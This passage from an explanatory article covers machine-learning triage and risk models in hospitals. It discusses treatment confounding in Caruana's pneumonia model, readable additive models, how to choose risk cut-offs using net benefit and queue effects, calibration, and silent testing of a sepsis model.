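The 2015 paper presents intensive care as the established reason asthmatics with pneumonia died less often. Caruana is more cautious in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017), where he reports that the project's doctors thought most asthmatics were probably admitted at once and possibly sent to intensive care. He adds that people with asthma watch their breathing closely and may seek help sooner. In a 2018 Microsoft Research podcast, he said the asthmatics had almost half the other patients' chance of dying. None of these accounts reports how many asthmatics went to intensive care, or compares similar asthmatics who did and did not go.

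Selection bias, in which the way patients enter a dataset distorts comparisons within it, could also explain the lower death rate among asthmatics. Everyone in the first set was an inpatient. Doctors who consider asthma dangerous may admit asthmatics with mild pneumonia as a precaution but send home patients without asthma whose pneumonia is equally mild. The asthmatics in hospital would then be less ill, on average, than the other inpatients, and a smaller share would die even if intensive care made no difference. The model adjusts for recorded signs of severity, such as breathing rate and blood oxygen, but not for everything a doctor notices.

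Under either explanation, the low death rate among hospitalized asthmatics is poor evidence that an asthmatic can safely stay at home. If intensive care saved many lives, the risk without it is far higher than the records suggest, but if doctors mostly admitted milder cases, the difference is smaller.

### A model that doctors can read

In 2015, Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 inpatients with a model that was both readable and flexible. There were 46 findings for each patient, and 1,542 of the patients (10.86%) had died. The researchers kept the original split, with 9,847 patients for training and 4,352 for testing. Their model has the form

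g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here y is 1 if the patient died and 0 if not, so E[y] is the predicted probability of death, p. The function g converts that probability to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Log-odds can take any value, so the model can add any amount to them without producing a probability below 0% or above 100%. The constant β₀ is the starting log-odds for every patient.

Each fⱼ is a curve showing how much one finding, such as age, adds to or subtracts from the risk. The curve can bend in the new model, while logistic regression allows only a straight line unless someone first divides the finding into ranges by hand. The age curve stays flat at about −0.27 until 50 and reaches about +0.35 at 86. This difference of 0.62 means that, with everything else equal, an 86-year-old's odds of dying are e^0.62, or about 1.9, times those of someone under 50.

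The last sum covers pairs of findings whose joint effect differs from their separate effects added together. Among patients without cancer, for example, risk rises with age, but among those with cancer it is highest in the youngest adults, perhaps because their cancers began in childhood. The researchers kept ten of the 1,035 possible pairs, which gave a model of 56 terms. A doctor can look at each term as a graph.

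The two additive models were also the most accurate of those tested in 2015, while logistic regression, which is readable too, was the least accurate:

| Method | AUC | Can a doctor inspect every term? |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | Yes |
| Random forest | 0.846 | No |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.849 | No |
| Additive model, single findings only | 0.854 | Yes |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | Yes |

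These differences are small. In 1997, Cooper and colleagues found the error rates of their eight models so close that a study would need between about 27,000 and 2.6 million patients to tell logistic regression apart from the others. The 2015 comparison also comes from the people who developed the additive method. It is therefore weak evidence that additive models are better, but it shows that a model can be readable without being less accurate on data like these. In a second test, the researchers predicted which of about 100,000 patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The additive model and the boosted trees both had an AUC of 0.78.

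### Changing the asthma term

The asthma graph in the new model sloped downwards, as the rule from the 1990s would suggest. Caruana and colleagues propose that an expert could either set the asthma term to zero, so that asthma no longer directly affects the prediction, or redraw the graph so that asthma raises the predicted risk.

The asthma terms and cut-off in this example are invented. Suppose a patient's other findings are average and leave the total at the baseline of −2.197. Before the asthma term is added, the probability of death is 1 / (1 + e^2.197), or 10%. The original model's asthma term of −0.3 lowers the total to −2.497 and the probability to 7.6%. The repaired model's term of +0.3 raises the total to −1.897 and the probability to 13.0%. If the hospital labels everyone below 8% low risk, only the original model would label this patient safe to go home. A real cut-off for sending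 people home would be much lower.

The two repairs can lead to different decisions. The second patient in the table is a little healthier, with other findings that add up to −2.6.

| Asthma term | Patient with average findings | Healthier patient |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 (as learned) | 7.6%, low-risk label | 5.2%, low-risk label |
| 0 (removed) | 10.0%, no label | 6.9%, low-risk label |
| +0.3 (redrawn) | 13.0%, no label | 9.1%, no label |

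Removing the asthma term changes the decision for the first patient but not for the second. Experts therefore have to decide how dangerous asthma is. They have to rely on other research or their own judgement, because every asthmatic in the inpatient records received hospital care.

The hospital also cannot confirm the repair by testing the new model on past patients. The original asthma term described those patients correctly, so the repaired model will probably score slightly worse. A buyer who compares the two models by AUC alone could choose the unrepaired one.

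### Other patterns worth questioning

The readable model also showed problems that the 1990s team had missed. Chronic lung disease and chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. Caruana later added heart disease to the list. He suggested that people who have had a heart attack will rush to hospital at the first odd feeling in the chest, and that staff will see them quickly.

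This explanation may be right about heart disease, but it fits the chest pain finding less well. The 2015 paper calls the input "history of chest pain", but the 1997 description of the same database calls it *pleuritic* chest pain, a sharp pain on breathing that pneumonia itself can cause. A patient with that pain has a symptom of the current illness rather than a history of heart trouble. People can easily think of an explanation for a surprising graph, so a hospital should check how staff recorded the finding before accepting one.

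Some of the oddities arose because the database used zero for both normal and missing results. For blood urea nitrogen, a blood test that can reveal kidney damage, the model treated zero as a sign of lower risk. This fit the training data, because doctors tend not to order the test for patients who look well. At triage, though, nobody has had time to order it, so a tool that entered zero for every new arrival would lower everyone's estimated risk, including that of patients in kidney failure.

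Heart rate had a similar problem. The database recorded it as zero for 91% of patients and contained no values between 40 and 120. If a hospital connected the model to its monitors, an ordinary reading of 80 would fall in a range where the model had no training data.

The database recorded each patient's most abnormal findings from the first 48 hours in hospital, while a triage nurse has only those from the first few minutes. Someone who arrived with a breathing rate of 22 and reached 36 the next day would appear in the training data at 36. The model would therefore be trained on few examples of patients who look fairly well on arrival and deteriorate later, and a low-risk label endangers those patients most.

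The age curve also showed a small jump in risk at about 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors may treat people over 85 differently, or that the jump may be an accident of the data. In his slides, Caruana advises suspicion whenever risk jumps at a round number, because human decisions and policies are far more likely than biology to change there.

### Right for an insurer, wrong for triage

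The unrepaired model can be better than the repaired one for forecasting. An insurer setting aside money for next year's care needs to know how many pneumonia patients will survive under the treatment they normally get. If asthmatics normally get intensive care and survive, a model that predicts this is correct, and changing the asthma term to +0.3 would make the insurer's forecast worse.

The insurer's forecast doesn't change the patient's treatment, but a triage tool can, so it needs to estimate what would happen if the patient waited or went home. Caruana concludes that whether the data and the model are right depends on how they are used. The same applies to a hospital's bed-planning model, because if a nurse uses its predictions to decide who can wait, patients may lose the care that made those predictions accurate.

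A hospital can therefore ask any vendor that trains its model on deaths or intensive care which treatments the training patients received and whether the tool's advice will affect who receives them, since knowing that the model is accurate doesn't settle either question.

### What experts can miss

Reading a model helps only if the reader can recognize an error. The asthma term stood out because its direction was wrong. Treatment can also make a danger look smaller without reversing it, and that error is harder to notice. Suppose diabetes would add 0.7 to a pneumonia patient's log-odds under ordinary care, but the model learns only 0.2 because diabetics get closer monitoring. Doctors expect diabetes to raise the risk, and the graph shows that it does, so reviewers have no reason to question it. For a diabetic whose other findings give a risk of 5.7%, the model estimates 6.9% when the risk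 under ordinary care would be 10.9%. With a cut-off of 8%, the model wrongly labels this patient low-risk.

Experts can also be wrong about medicine. A surprising term may be a real discovery, and a team that redraws every graph to match its expectations will erase it. Caruana and colleagues warn that a feature of a graph may come from chance, other variables, something nobody measured or a true cause, and that the model can't be used to determine which. An expert who edits a term is adding a medical judgement to the model, so the hospital should record who made the change, on what evidence and how large it was.

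Caruana argues that deleting asthma from the data and retraining the model does not solve the problem. In the pneumonia database, other columns still reveal which patients have asthma. One column counts how many of ten listed diseases, including asthma, each patient has. A patient with a count of one and none of the other nine diseases must have asthma. If logistic regression originally gave asthma a weight of −0.3, it can produce exactly the same predictions without the asthma column by lowering the weight on the count by 0.3 and raising the weight on each of the other nine diseases by 0.3. Most substitutes for the asthma column are less exact. Wheezing, for instance, is common in asthma but has other causes, so a retrained model might transfer only part of the effect to it.

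Caruana therefore recommends keeping suspect inputs during training and editing their terms afterwards. Keeping asthma in the model lets its term absorb most of the effect, which makes the effect easier to find and change. But the edit may still be incomplete, because wheezing and the disease count can also carry part of the effect. After changing a term, the team should compare the new predictions for real asthmatic patients with the old ones, not just look at the edited graph.

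Larger models are also harder to check. A group of doctors could review the pneumonia model's 56 terms in an afternoon, but the model for predicting hospital readmission had more than 4,000, and Caruana and colleagues did not try to present them all. They suggest sorting terms by importance, for example by how much the AUC falls when a term is removed or by the largest effect the term has on any patient. A rare disease hardly affects the AUC, so sorting by AUC would put its term near the bottom of the list even if the term gave every patient with that disease a dangerously low score.

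### The case for readable models

These weaknesses don't justify choosing a model that people can't read. A neural network trained on the same records would contain the same hidden treatment effects, and the hospital would have fewer ways to find them. The 1990s team found one suspicious pattern in the rule learner, the asthma rule, and the additive model revealed several more. In an interview in the North Carolina Medical Journal, Caruana claimed that every model ever trained on medical data has learned about half a dozen things that are wrong for its intended use. Nobody could verify a claim that broad, and he has spent years promoting readable models, but the pneumonia data alone contained that many suspicious patterns.

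In his later slides, he goes further and argues that, for data in tables, hospitals no longer have to choose between accuracy and readability. He recommends this kind of additive model under a newer name, explainable boosting machines, which are available as free software. His claim covers vital signs, diagnoses and blood tests, but not a triage nurse's free-text note. A tool that leaves out the note to stay readable may miss details such as the sudden start of a headache.

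Many hospitals will buy a tool whose workings the vendor keeps secret. They can still test it by entering pairs of invented patients who are identical except for one finding. If adding asthma, heart disease or chest pain makes the recommended triage level less urgent, the hospital should ask why. This test is inexpensive, but it checks only the findings that someone thinks to vary.

A broader check is what Caruana calls distillation. In the Microsoft Research podcast, he describes training a readable model to imitate a neural network's predictions and then examining that model. A hospital could run the vendor's tool on its past patients and fit an additive model to the tool's predictions. The additive model's graphs would describe the tool only as accurately as that model matched its predictions, so the hospital should look closely at the patients on whom the two disagree.

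Explanations for each patient, like those TriageGO displays, may also reveal an error. A tool with the asthma error would list asthma as a reason for its low risk estimate, but a busy nurse might not notice the mistake.

### Predicting risk without the treatment

Repairing a model by hand requires someone to guess how dangerous a disease is without aggressive treatment. Estimating that risk from data instead requires recording the treatment each patient received and predicting what would have happened under a treatment that many of them did not receive.

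Looking only at the asthmatics who went without intensive care isn't enough, because doctors usually had a reason for keeping them out. Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 asthmatics with pneumonia, 600 of them mildly ill and 400 severely ill. Only 100 go without intensive care, and 90 of those are mildly ill.

| Severity | Share of all asthmatics | Patients without intensive care | Deaths among them |
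|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 60% | 90 | 9 (10%) |
| Severe | 40% | 10 | 4 (40%) |
| Total | 100% | 100 | 13 (13%) |

The raw death rate without intensive care is 13%, but it comes mostly from mild cases. To estimate the rate if nobody had intensive care, an analyst weights each group's death rate by that group's share of all asthmatics:

(0.6 × 10%) + (0.4 × 40%) = 22%

Statisticians call this standardization. With dozens of findings instead of two levels of severity, a model replaces the table, but the principle is the same. The 22% result gives the team, which previously had only an opinion, a reason to make a particular correction to the asthma term.

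The method depends on two conditions that hospital records often fail to meet. First, the records must contain whatever led doctors to choose one treatment over another. If doctors sent the sickest-looking patients to intensive care and nobody wrote down how the patients looked, the 22% will still be too low. Second, enough similar patients must have gone without the treatment. The severe group's 40% comes from ten people, and one more death would raise the overall estimate from 22% to 26%. If every severe case had gone to intensive care, the method couldn't have produced an estimate. Caruana gives the example of a hospital that gives aspirin to every patient with a certain heart condition. Its records can't show what happens to those patients without aspirin, no matter how many it collects.

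The original pneumonia data did not meet the second condition because they included no patients treated at home. Cooper and colleagues recognized this in 1997 and planned to use the second set of patients to predict outcomes separately for treatment at home and in hospital. That would have addressed the asthma problem more directly than editing a term. But their 2005 estimate of the neural network's benefits assumed that patients moved from hospital to home would have had the same outcomes.

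For triage, the developer also has to define "without treatment". Nearly every patient in an emergency department eventually gets care, so the relevant risk is that of waiting two hours instead of ten minutes. Crowding could make this risk easier to estimate than the risk of home treatment, because similar patients wait longer when the department is busier. But the comparison could still mislead, because everyone's treatment may be worse on busy days and nurses will still try to move the sickest people forward.

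A trial may answer the question when past records can't. Cooper and colleagues proposed randomly assigning doctors to work with or without the model's predictions, then comparing how their patients fared. The doctors would still make every decision, so no patient would be sent home at random. The trial would have to take place early in the tool's use, because a tool that changes who gets treated also changes the records used to train its next version.

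## Setting the cut-off for a low-risk label

A triage model estimates each patient's risk as a probability, such as 0.7%. The cut-off is the predicted risk below which the tool gives a low-risk label. Even if every estimate is correct, people still have to choose the cut-off to decide who can wait. Hospitals can use the same model with different cut-offs, and a sensible cut-off depends on what happens to the patients on either side of it. For these reasons, *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) calls it a myth that the cut-off is part of the model, though developers often treat it that way.

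A label also discards information. With a cut-off of 0.5%, a patient with a 0.49% risk gets the same label as one at 0.01%, but a different label from one at 0.51%. Wynants and colleagues would often rather give doctors and patients the probability itself, but they accept risk groups in emergency medicine, where staff have little time to deliberate.

### Two cut-offs for the same patients

Suppose a model estimates risk for each of 10,000 emergency patients, of whom 200 are truly high-risk. Cut-off A labels patients as low-risk if their estimated risk is below 0.4%, and cut-off B does so if it is below 1%.

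| | Cut-off A (0.4%) | Cut-off B (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a low-risk label | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| High-risk patients among them (undertriage) | 6 | 20 |
| Labels that are right | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Sensitivity | 194 of 200 (97%) | 180 of 200 (90%) |
| Patients without a label who could have waited (overtriage) | 6,806 | 4,820 |

A vendor could truthfully advertise either cut-off as more than 99% reliable. Their reliability differs by only 0.2 percentage points, but cut-off B misses more than three times as many high-risk patients as the other.

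B correctly tells another 1,986 people that they can wait, but it also misses 14 more high-risk cases. The fairest way to judge that trade-off is to look only at the 2,000 patients whose label changes, of whom 14 (0.7%) are high-risk. The figure for all 5,000 patients labelled low-risk under B is only 0.4%, because it includes the 3,000 safest patients, who would have had the label anyway.

### Putting a price on each error

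Whether 0.7% is too high depends on how bad each error is. Take a patient whose probability of being high-risk is p. If the tool gives a low-risk label, the expected cost is p × (cost of undertriage). If it doesn't, the expected cost is (1 − p) × (cost of overtriage). The two are equal at

p* = cost of overtriage / (cost of overtriage + cost of undertriage)

Giving a patient the low-risk label does less expected harm than withholding it only if the patient's risk is below p*. If a missed case is 200 times as bad as an unnecessary place in the faster queue, p* is 1/201, or about 0.5%. The 2,000 patients between the two cut-offs have an average risk of 0.7%, so as a group they should not get the label. Using B's overall figure of 0.4% instead would have led to the opposite conclusion.

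The harm from each kind of error can be measured in patient outcomes instead of money. For an ovarian cancer model, Wynants and colleagues use the percentage of patients who die or suffer severe harm. They put it at 95% for a missed cancer and 15% for a detected one, since treatment doesn't save everybody, so missing a cancer adds 80 percentage points. For unnecessary surgery, they put it at 5%. The cut-off for surgery is therefore 5 / (5 + 80), or about 6%.

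A hospital should measure the harm of undertriage in the same way, by how much harm the delay adds. That depends partly on what the department does apart from triage. Undertriaged heart-attack patients at Kaiser Permanente lost almost no time, because nurses arranged a rapid electrocardiogram regardless of triage level.

The cut-off also depends on what happens to patients labelled low-risk. A clinician will still examine a patient on the fast track, perhaps within the hour, but a patient who is sent home may not be examined again. If a hospital judged a missed case to be 200 times as bad as overtriage for fast-track patients and 2,000 times as bad for patients sent home, the cut-offs would be 0.5% and 0.05%, so one low-risk label can't serve both purposes. A vendor that keeps its cut-offs secret, as TriageGO's does, also hides how it weighed missed cases against overtriage.

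Software can pick a cut-off without anyone specifying how bad each kind of error is, but its method still weighs one against the other. Minimizing the total number of errors treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad. In the ovarian cancer data, this gave a cut-off of 31%, at which the model found 88% of cancers, compared with 98% at the 6% cut-off. In triage, weighing the two errors equally would put p* at 50%, so patients would be labeled low-risk unless they were more likely than not to be in danger.

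Another common method, Youden's index, maximizes the sum of sensitivity and specificity, where specificity is the share of correct labels among patients who can wait. The invented department has 49 such patients for every high-risk one, so this method counts one missed case as equal to 49 overtriaged patients. Using it, the department would choose B. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* includes the index among the options it offers clinicians, but also gives them a table of the number of alerts, the sensitivity and the share of correct alerts at several cut-offs. The clinical team then chooses a cut-off, taking its workload into account.

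The figure of 200 has to come from someone's judgement, because no dataset contains it. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one serious prostate cancer. That doctor is using a cut-off of 10%, which treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The equivalent question for a triage nurse is how many people who could have waited she would keep in the faster queue to avoid sending one high-risk patient to the slower one. Clinicians will disagree about this, and Wynants and colleagues note that doctors' valuations tend to differ from those of patients, whose views they think matter more. A hospital is therefore more likely to end up with a range than a single number.

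### Net benefit

Net benefit shows whether a choice of cut-off holds up across that range. It credits the tool for each high-risk patient it identifies (a true positive, TP) and subtracts a penalty for each overtriaged patient (a false positive, FP). For n patients,

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p*/(1 − p*)

The last term is the exchange rate between the two errors. When a missed case is 200 times as bad, it equals 1/200.

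Cut-off A: 194/10,000 − (6,806/10,000) × 1/200 = 0.0160

Cut-off B: 180/10,000 − (4,820/10,000) × 1/200 = 0.0156

A net benefit of 0.0160 is equivalent to finding 160 high-risk patients in every 10,000 without overtriaging anyone. Vickers and colleagues also insist on comparing a model with the simplest alternatives. One alternative is to label no one low-risk, which finds all 200 high-risk patients but overtriages the other 9,800. The table gives the net benefit per 10,000 visits for three weightings of overtriage against missed high-risk patients.

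| A missed case is worse by a factor of | Cut-off A | Cut-off B | No low-risk labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 126 | 132 | 102 |
| 200 | 160 | 156 | 151 |
| 1,000 | 187 | 175 | 190 |

B is best if the factor is below about 142, and A is best from about 142 to 499. Clinicians whose estimates range from 150 to 450 can therefore agree on A without agreeing on the exact factor. If they consider a missed case 1,000 times as bad, neither cut-off is strict enough. They would need one near 0.1%, and the model might not be accurate enough at that level to be useful.

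Giving no low-risk labels is a weak baseline, because nurses already send some patients to the fast track. A hospital should calculate the net benefit of its nurses' own decisions on the same patients and report it in another column.

Researchers usually plot net benefit against the cut-off as a decision curve. Vickers and colleagues warn against using the curve to choose the best cut-off, because clinical judgement has to set the range of cut-offs first. The plotted range also matters. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, a paper on screening for opioid misuse, plots cut-offs from 5% to 50%. A triage tool could look excellent on such a graph, but the buyer couldn't tell from it how the tool performs at 0.5%.

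### How a queue changes the costs

Net benefit assigns the same harm to every overtriaged patient. In an emergency department, that harm grows with the queue, because each patient who moves forward unnecessarily delays the people behind. Wynants and colleagues make this point about waiting lists for specialist care. If the harm of overtriage doubled to 2 and the harm of undertriage stayed at 200, p* would rise to 2/202, or about 1%, and B would become the right cut-off.

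But crowding also makes undertriage worse, since a patient at the back of a long queue waits longer. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, provide a way to work out both effects. They are researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, and they modelled software that flags urgent scans for radiologists. Flagged scans go first, interrupting other work if necessary, and the rest wait until no flagged scan remains. In their simplest version, with a single radiologist and no software, the average wait is

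wait = T × ρ / (1 − ρ)

where T is the average time per case and ρ is the share of the time that the radiologist is busy. If each case takes ten minutes, the wait is 10 minutes when ρ is 50% and 90 minutes when it is 90%.

The same kind of queue can describe one doctor who spends ten minutes on each patient and sees those labelled low-risk last. The table shows the average waits in minutes.

| | Doctor busy 50% of the time | Doctor busy 90% of the time |
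|---|---|---|
| Everyone in order of arrival | 10 | 90 |
| Cut-off A: no label | 5 | 17 |
| Cut-off A: low-risk label | 21 | 260 |
| Cut-off B: no label | 3 | 8 |
| Cut-off B: low-risk label | 17 | 172 |

The average wait for all patients stays at 10 minutes on the quiet day and 90 on the crowded day under either cut-off, because the tool changes the order in which patients are seen but adds no doctors. Thompson and colleagues found that flagging saves the most time in busy, short-staffed settings. The table shows the same pattern, with cut-off A saving a correctly identified high-risk patient 73 minutes on the crowded day but only 5 on the quiet one.

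Overtriage causes longer delays when the hospital is crowded, so switching from A to B saves each unlabelled patient about 9 minutes on the crowded day, compared with 2 on the quiet day. However, the 14 extra patients missed under B wait 172 minutes on the crowded day, instead of 17 under A. Averaged over all 200 high-risk patients, the wait on the quiet day is 5.8 minutes under A and 4.7 under B. On the crowded day it is 24.3 under A and 24.5 under B, so crowding removes B's advantage. The average probably makes B look better than it is, because a delay of almost three hours can kill a patient whom a nine-minute delay would not have harmed.

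This result depends on where labelled patients are sent. If they go to a fast track with its own staff, they leave the main queue and may be seen sooner than anyone else in the middle of the range. The missed patients then wait less, which makes the case for B on a crowded day much stronger.

A firm limit on capacity also favours B, unless staff see the unlabelled patients in order of predicted risk. Singh, Shah and Vickers, in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, adjust net benefit for a hospital's resources. Suppose staff can see only 5,000 of the 10,000 patients promptly. Cut-off A leaves 7,000 without a label, and if staff choose among them without regard to risk, they will reach about 139 of the 194 high-risk patients. The net benefit falls from 160 per 10,000 to 114, well below B's 156. But staff could instead take the 5,000 patients with the highest predicted risks,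 who are exactly the patients B leaves unlabelled. The hospital then gets B's order of treatment without telling another 2,000 people that they are low risk.

### Should the cut-off move on busy days?

Clinicians already change their standards when resources run short. *Triage of Patients Consulted for ICU Admission During Times of ICU-Bed Shortage* cites several studies in which patients were less likely to get an intensive care bed when fewer were free. Supporters of a movable cut-off can argue that a written rule with limits agreed in advance is safer than hundreds of unrecorded individual adjustments.

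There is a similar debate about cancer referrals. *Is now the time to rethink risk thresholds in cancer referral guidelines?* criticizes a fixed 3% threshold because types of cancer differ in the capacity to investigate them, the harm of a late diagnosis and the benefit of treatment. This supports different cut-offs for different kinds of patient, and perhaps for different hospitals, but gives less support for treating the same kind of patient differently from day to day.

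*Age, Risk, and Life Expectancy in Norwegian Intensive Care* sets out two ethical principles for scarce treatment, which conflict over whether to move the cut-off. The first is to produce the most health across the population, which could justify moving the cut-off whenever the balance of harms changes. The second is to give patients in equal situations equal opportunities. Under the second principle, a patient with a 0.7% risk who gets a low-risk label only because the waiting room is full has a complaint. A defender of the movable cut-off could reply that the situations aren't equal, since a patient who arrives when the waiting room is full is competing with more people for the same doctor.

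There are also practical objections. A patient's condition is just as dangerous on a busy day, which is why the Emergency Nurses Association tells nurses not to let the number of free beds influence the triage level. A nurse who has learned what the label means under A may not notice that it has become less reliable. Many departments are crowded nearly every day, so a cut-off meant for emergencies could become the normal one. The shortage would then appear in the records as a fall in the number of urgent patients.

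These objections seem decisive when a low-risk label sends people to the back of a shared queue, particularly since the queue calculation shows little gain from moving the cut-off. The best case for moving it on busy days is a well-staffed fast track. Even there, the hospital should set the busy-day cut-off in advance and count the missed cases separately.

A department can also limit the damage from a wrong label by changing how it orders the queue. *Machine learning-based patient selection in an emergency department* (2022) describes a rule under which patients collect priority points as they wait, at a rate set by their triage grade and type of consultation. Each free doctor sees the patient with the most points. If unlabelled patients earned four points a minute and labelled patients one, a labelled patient who had waited two hours would have 120 points and would go ahead of any unlabelled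 patient who had waited less than 30 minutes. A high-risk patient wrongly labelled low-risk would then no longer wait behind every new arrival. Some other high-risk patients would wait a little longer as a result, so setting the rates also requires a judgement about the harm from each delay.

### When 0.5% doesn't mean 0.5%

The formula for p* works only if the model's probabilities are right. A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match the observed risks, so that about 5% of the patients given a risk of 5% have the outcome. The AUC doesn't measure calibration, because it depends only on how the model ranks patients. Vickers and colleagues point out that dividing every prediction by ten leaves the AUC unchanged, although a patient with a 40% risk of cancer would then be told it was 4% and might refuse a biopsy.

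A much smaller error would matter in triage. Suppose the model predicts half of each patient's true risk and the hospital sets the cut-off at 0.5%. Everyone whose true risk is below 1% then gets the low-risk label. The hospital has unknowingly adopted cut-off B, and 20 high-risk patients are labelled low-risk.

Errors of this kind can make using a model worse than using none. Vickers and colleagues cite a prostate cancer model that underestimated risk so much that doctors would have done better to biopsy every man with a raised blood test result. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* concludes that, in heart surgery, a poorly calibrated model will generally bring less benefit than its ability to rank patients suggests.

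A well-calibrated model can also have a high AUC even though the chosen cut-off misses too many high-risk patients. The AUC averages over every pair of a high-risk and a lower-risk patient, and most of those pairs are unrelated to the cut-off. If the model moved one of the 200 high-risk patients from the middle of the ranking to the bottom, the AUC would fall by 0.0025. Moving ten such patients would lower it by 0.025, which a buyer could easily overlook, but would raise the number missed at cut-off A from 6 to as many as 16.

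*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments* describes a model that used triage notes to predict admission to a neurological intensive care unit. The model had an AUC of 0.93 but a sensitivity of 58%. Its developers could have raised the sensitivity by lowering the cut-off, but this would have caused more false alarms, so the 58% reflects their choice of cut-off as well as the model's quality. The review also states that only three of its 14 studies reported calibration. The true number may be lower, since the review's own table records no calibration analysis for one of the three.

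Checking calibration near the cut-off requires data from many patients. The model predicts 14 high-risk cases among the 2,000 people between A and B, but the actual number could easily fall anywhere from 7 to 21 by chance alone. A hospital with 10,000 visits to examine therefore could not reliably distinguish a true risk of 0.4% from one of 1%. It would need far more data to check calibration at the 0.05% cut-off for sending people home.

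Good calibration overall can also hide a high-risk group. For example, 3 of the 6 patients missed under cut-off A might be among 100 people with asthma. The risk in that group would be 3%, while the average for everyone with the label would still be 0.2%. Checking the group separately would reveal this error but not treatment confounding, because the outcomes already reflect the care that patients received.

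### What the pooled results can support

The most recent attempt to combine the evidence has the same gap. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, Sami and colleagues, 2026), a review published in October, included 27 studies of digital triage, but only four were similar enough to pool. Those four, the newest from 2021, tested how well models predict critical care or deterioration in adults. Their combined AUC was 0.874 (95% confidence interval 0.845 to 0.898).

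The four results differed by much more than chance would explain, and the reviewers estimate that the AUC in a new setting could range from 0.803 to 0.922. Within each study, the model's AUC was higher than that of conventional triage, by 0.065 to 0.120. The reviewers could not pool those differences because the studies lacked the necessary statistics, and they could not pool calibration because the studies reported it too inconsistently. They rated one of the 14 prediction studies whose methods they assessed at low risk of bias.

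Ashour and colleagues also modelled what the tools might do in a department with 10,000 visits. They projected 12 to 38 fewer missed cases of critical illness and 45 to 120 more false alarms. The reviewers describe these figures as illustrative, and they are not counts from hospitals that have installed a tool.

The number of missed cases is the number of critically ill patients multiplied by (1 − sensitivity), and the number of false alarms is the number of other patients multiplied by (1 − specificity). The reviewers calculated both numbers for the tool and for conventional triage, then took the differences. Three assumptions affect the result most.

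The projected benefit depends partly on how common critical illness is. Where a study didn't report this, the reviewers assumed 5% to 10%. They called the assumption conservative, but a higher rate makes the benefit look larger because there are more misses to avoid. If 5% of patients are critically ill, 12 to 38 fewer misses implies that the tool raises sensitivity by 2.4 to 7.6 percentage points. In the study of 135,470 US visits, one of the four in the pooled AUC, only 2.1% had a critical care outcome. At that rate, the same gain in sensitivity would prevent 5 to 16 misses, while the false alarms would hardly change, at 46 to 124. The reviewers used 2.5%, rather than 5% to 10%, when they projected results for subgroups of patients.

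The projections also assume that the sensitivity and specificity from each study, at the cut-off its researchers happened to use, would hold in a different hospital. Not all of the studies concern critical illness in adults. They include Hong and colleagues' model of hospital admission at Yale, two models for detecting infection or sepsis, and one for children. The models can therefore make very different errors, such as missing a patient who needs admission or missing a case of septic shock.

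The last is how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, which matters less here than it did for cut-offs A and B. Even in the least favourable combination, 12 fewer misses against 120 more false alarms, the tool is better if a miss is more than ten times as bad as a false alarm. Few emergency doctors would put the figure lower. The projected advantage therefore depends almost entirely on whether the gain in sensitivity is real and whether staff act on the tool's warnings as the calculation assumes. The calculation also assumes that the 120th false alarm is no worse than the first, which is least likely to be true in a crowded department.

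## Testing the tool on the hospital's own patients

A hospital can run a silent test to check whether a promised gain in sensitivity is real before any patient depends on the tool. The tool scores patients as they arrive, while clinicians work as usual without seeing the scores. The hospital later compares the scores with what happened to each patient.

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent test at Mass General Brigham, a US health system with nine hospitals. The model came from Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records. It predicts sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs. It scored adult patients every 15 minutes during 198,494 hospital visits in 2024, and the team left it unchanged throughout. The model isn't a triage tool, since it keeps scoring patients long after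 triage. But its record is a useful guide for anyone buying one, because researchers have tested it at many hospitals and Dutta and colleagues call it perhaps the most widely implemented machine-learning model in health care.

### A silent test, step by step

Before the test starts, the hospital fixes the model version, the cut-off and the definition of a high-risk patient. The test counts only scores available while the nurse is choosing the triage level. Staff correct complaints and add diagnoses after triage, so a test on old records can give the tool information the nurse didn't have at triage. A live test avoids this and shows how often the score arrives too late or not at all.

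Hiding the scores matters because a visible warning can change the outcome used to judge it. If a sepsis alert leads to early treatment and the patient never develops sepsis, a correct warning looks like a false alarm. An alert may also prompt a doctor to order the tests that count towards a diagnosis of sepsis, which makes the alert look right. A silent test prevents both errors, but treatment can still confound the results because nurses speed up care for patients they recognize as urgent.

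Next, the hospital compares the tool with its nurses on the same patients. Both should send the same number of people to the slower queue, because a tool can miss fewer high-risk patients simply by labelling fewer people low-risk. Suppose the test covers 12,000 visits, 240 of them by high-risk patients. The nurses gave level 4 or 5 to 3,600 patients, and the tool labelled the same number low-risk. The table shows how the nurses and the tool classified the 240 high-risk patients.

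| | Nurse gave level 1, 2 or 3 | Nurse gave level 4 or 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool gave no low-risk label | 209 | 19 | 228 |
| Tool gave a low-risk label | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 216 | 24 | 240 |

The tool's sensitivity is 95% and the nurses' is 90%. The tool found 19 high-risk patients whom the nurses missed, so using it might help them catch such cases. The nurses found seven whom the tool missed, and patients like these could be missed if a nurse sees the tool's label and changes a correct decision.

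The hospital then checks calibration among the patients labeled low-risk. The sum of their predicted risks is the expected number of missed high-risk patients. If the sum is 7.2 and the actual number is 12, the model may be underestimating risk in this group, where underestimates matter most. Chance alone would produce 12 or more misses about 6% of the time, so the hospital should extend the test before drawing a conclusion.

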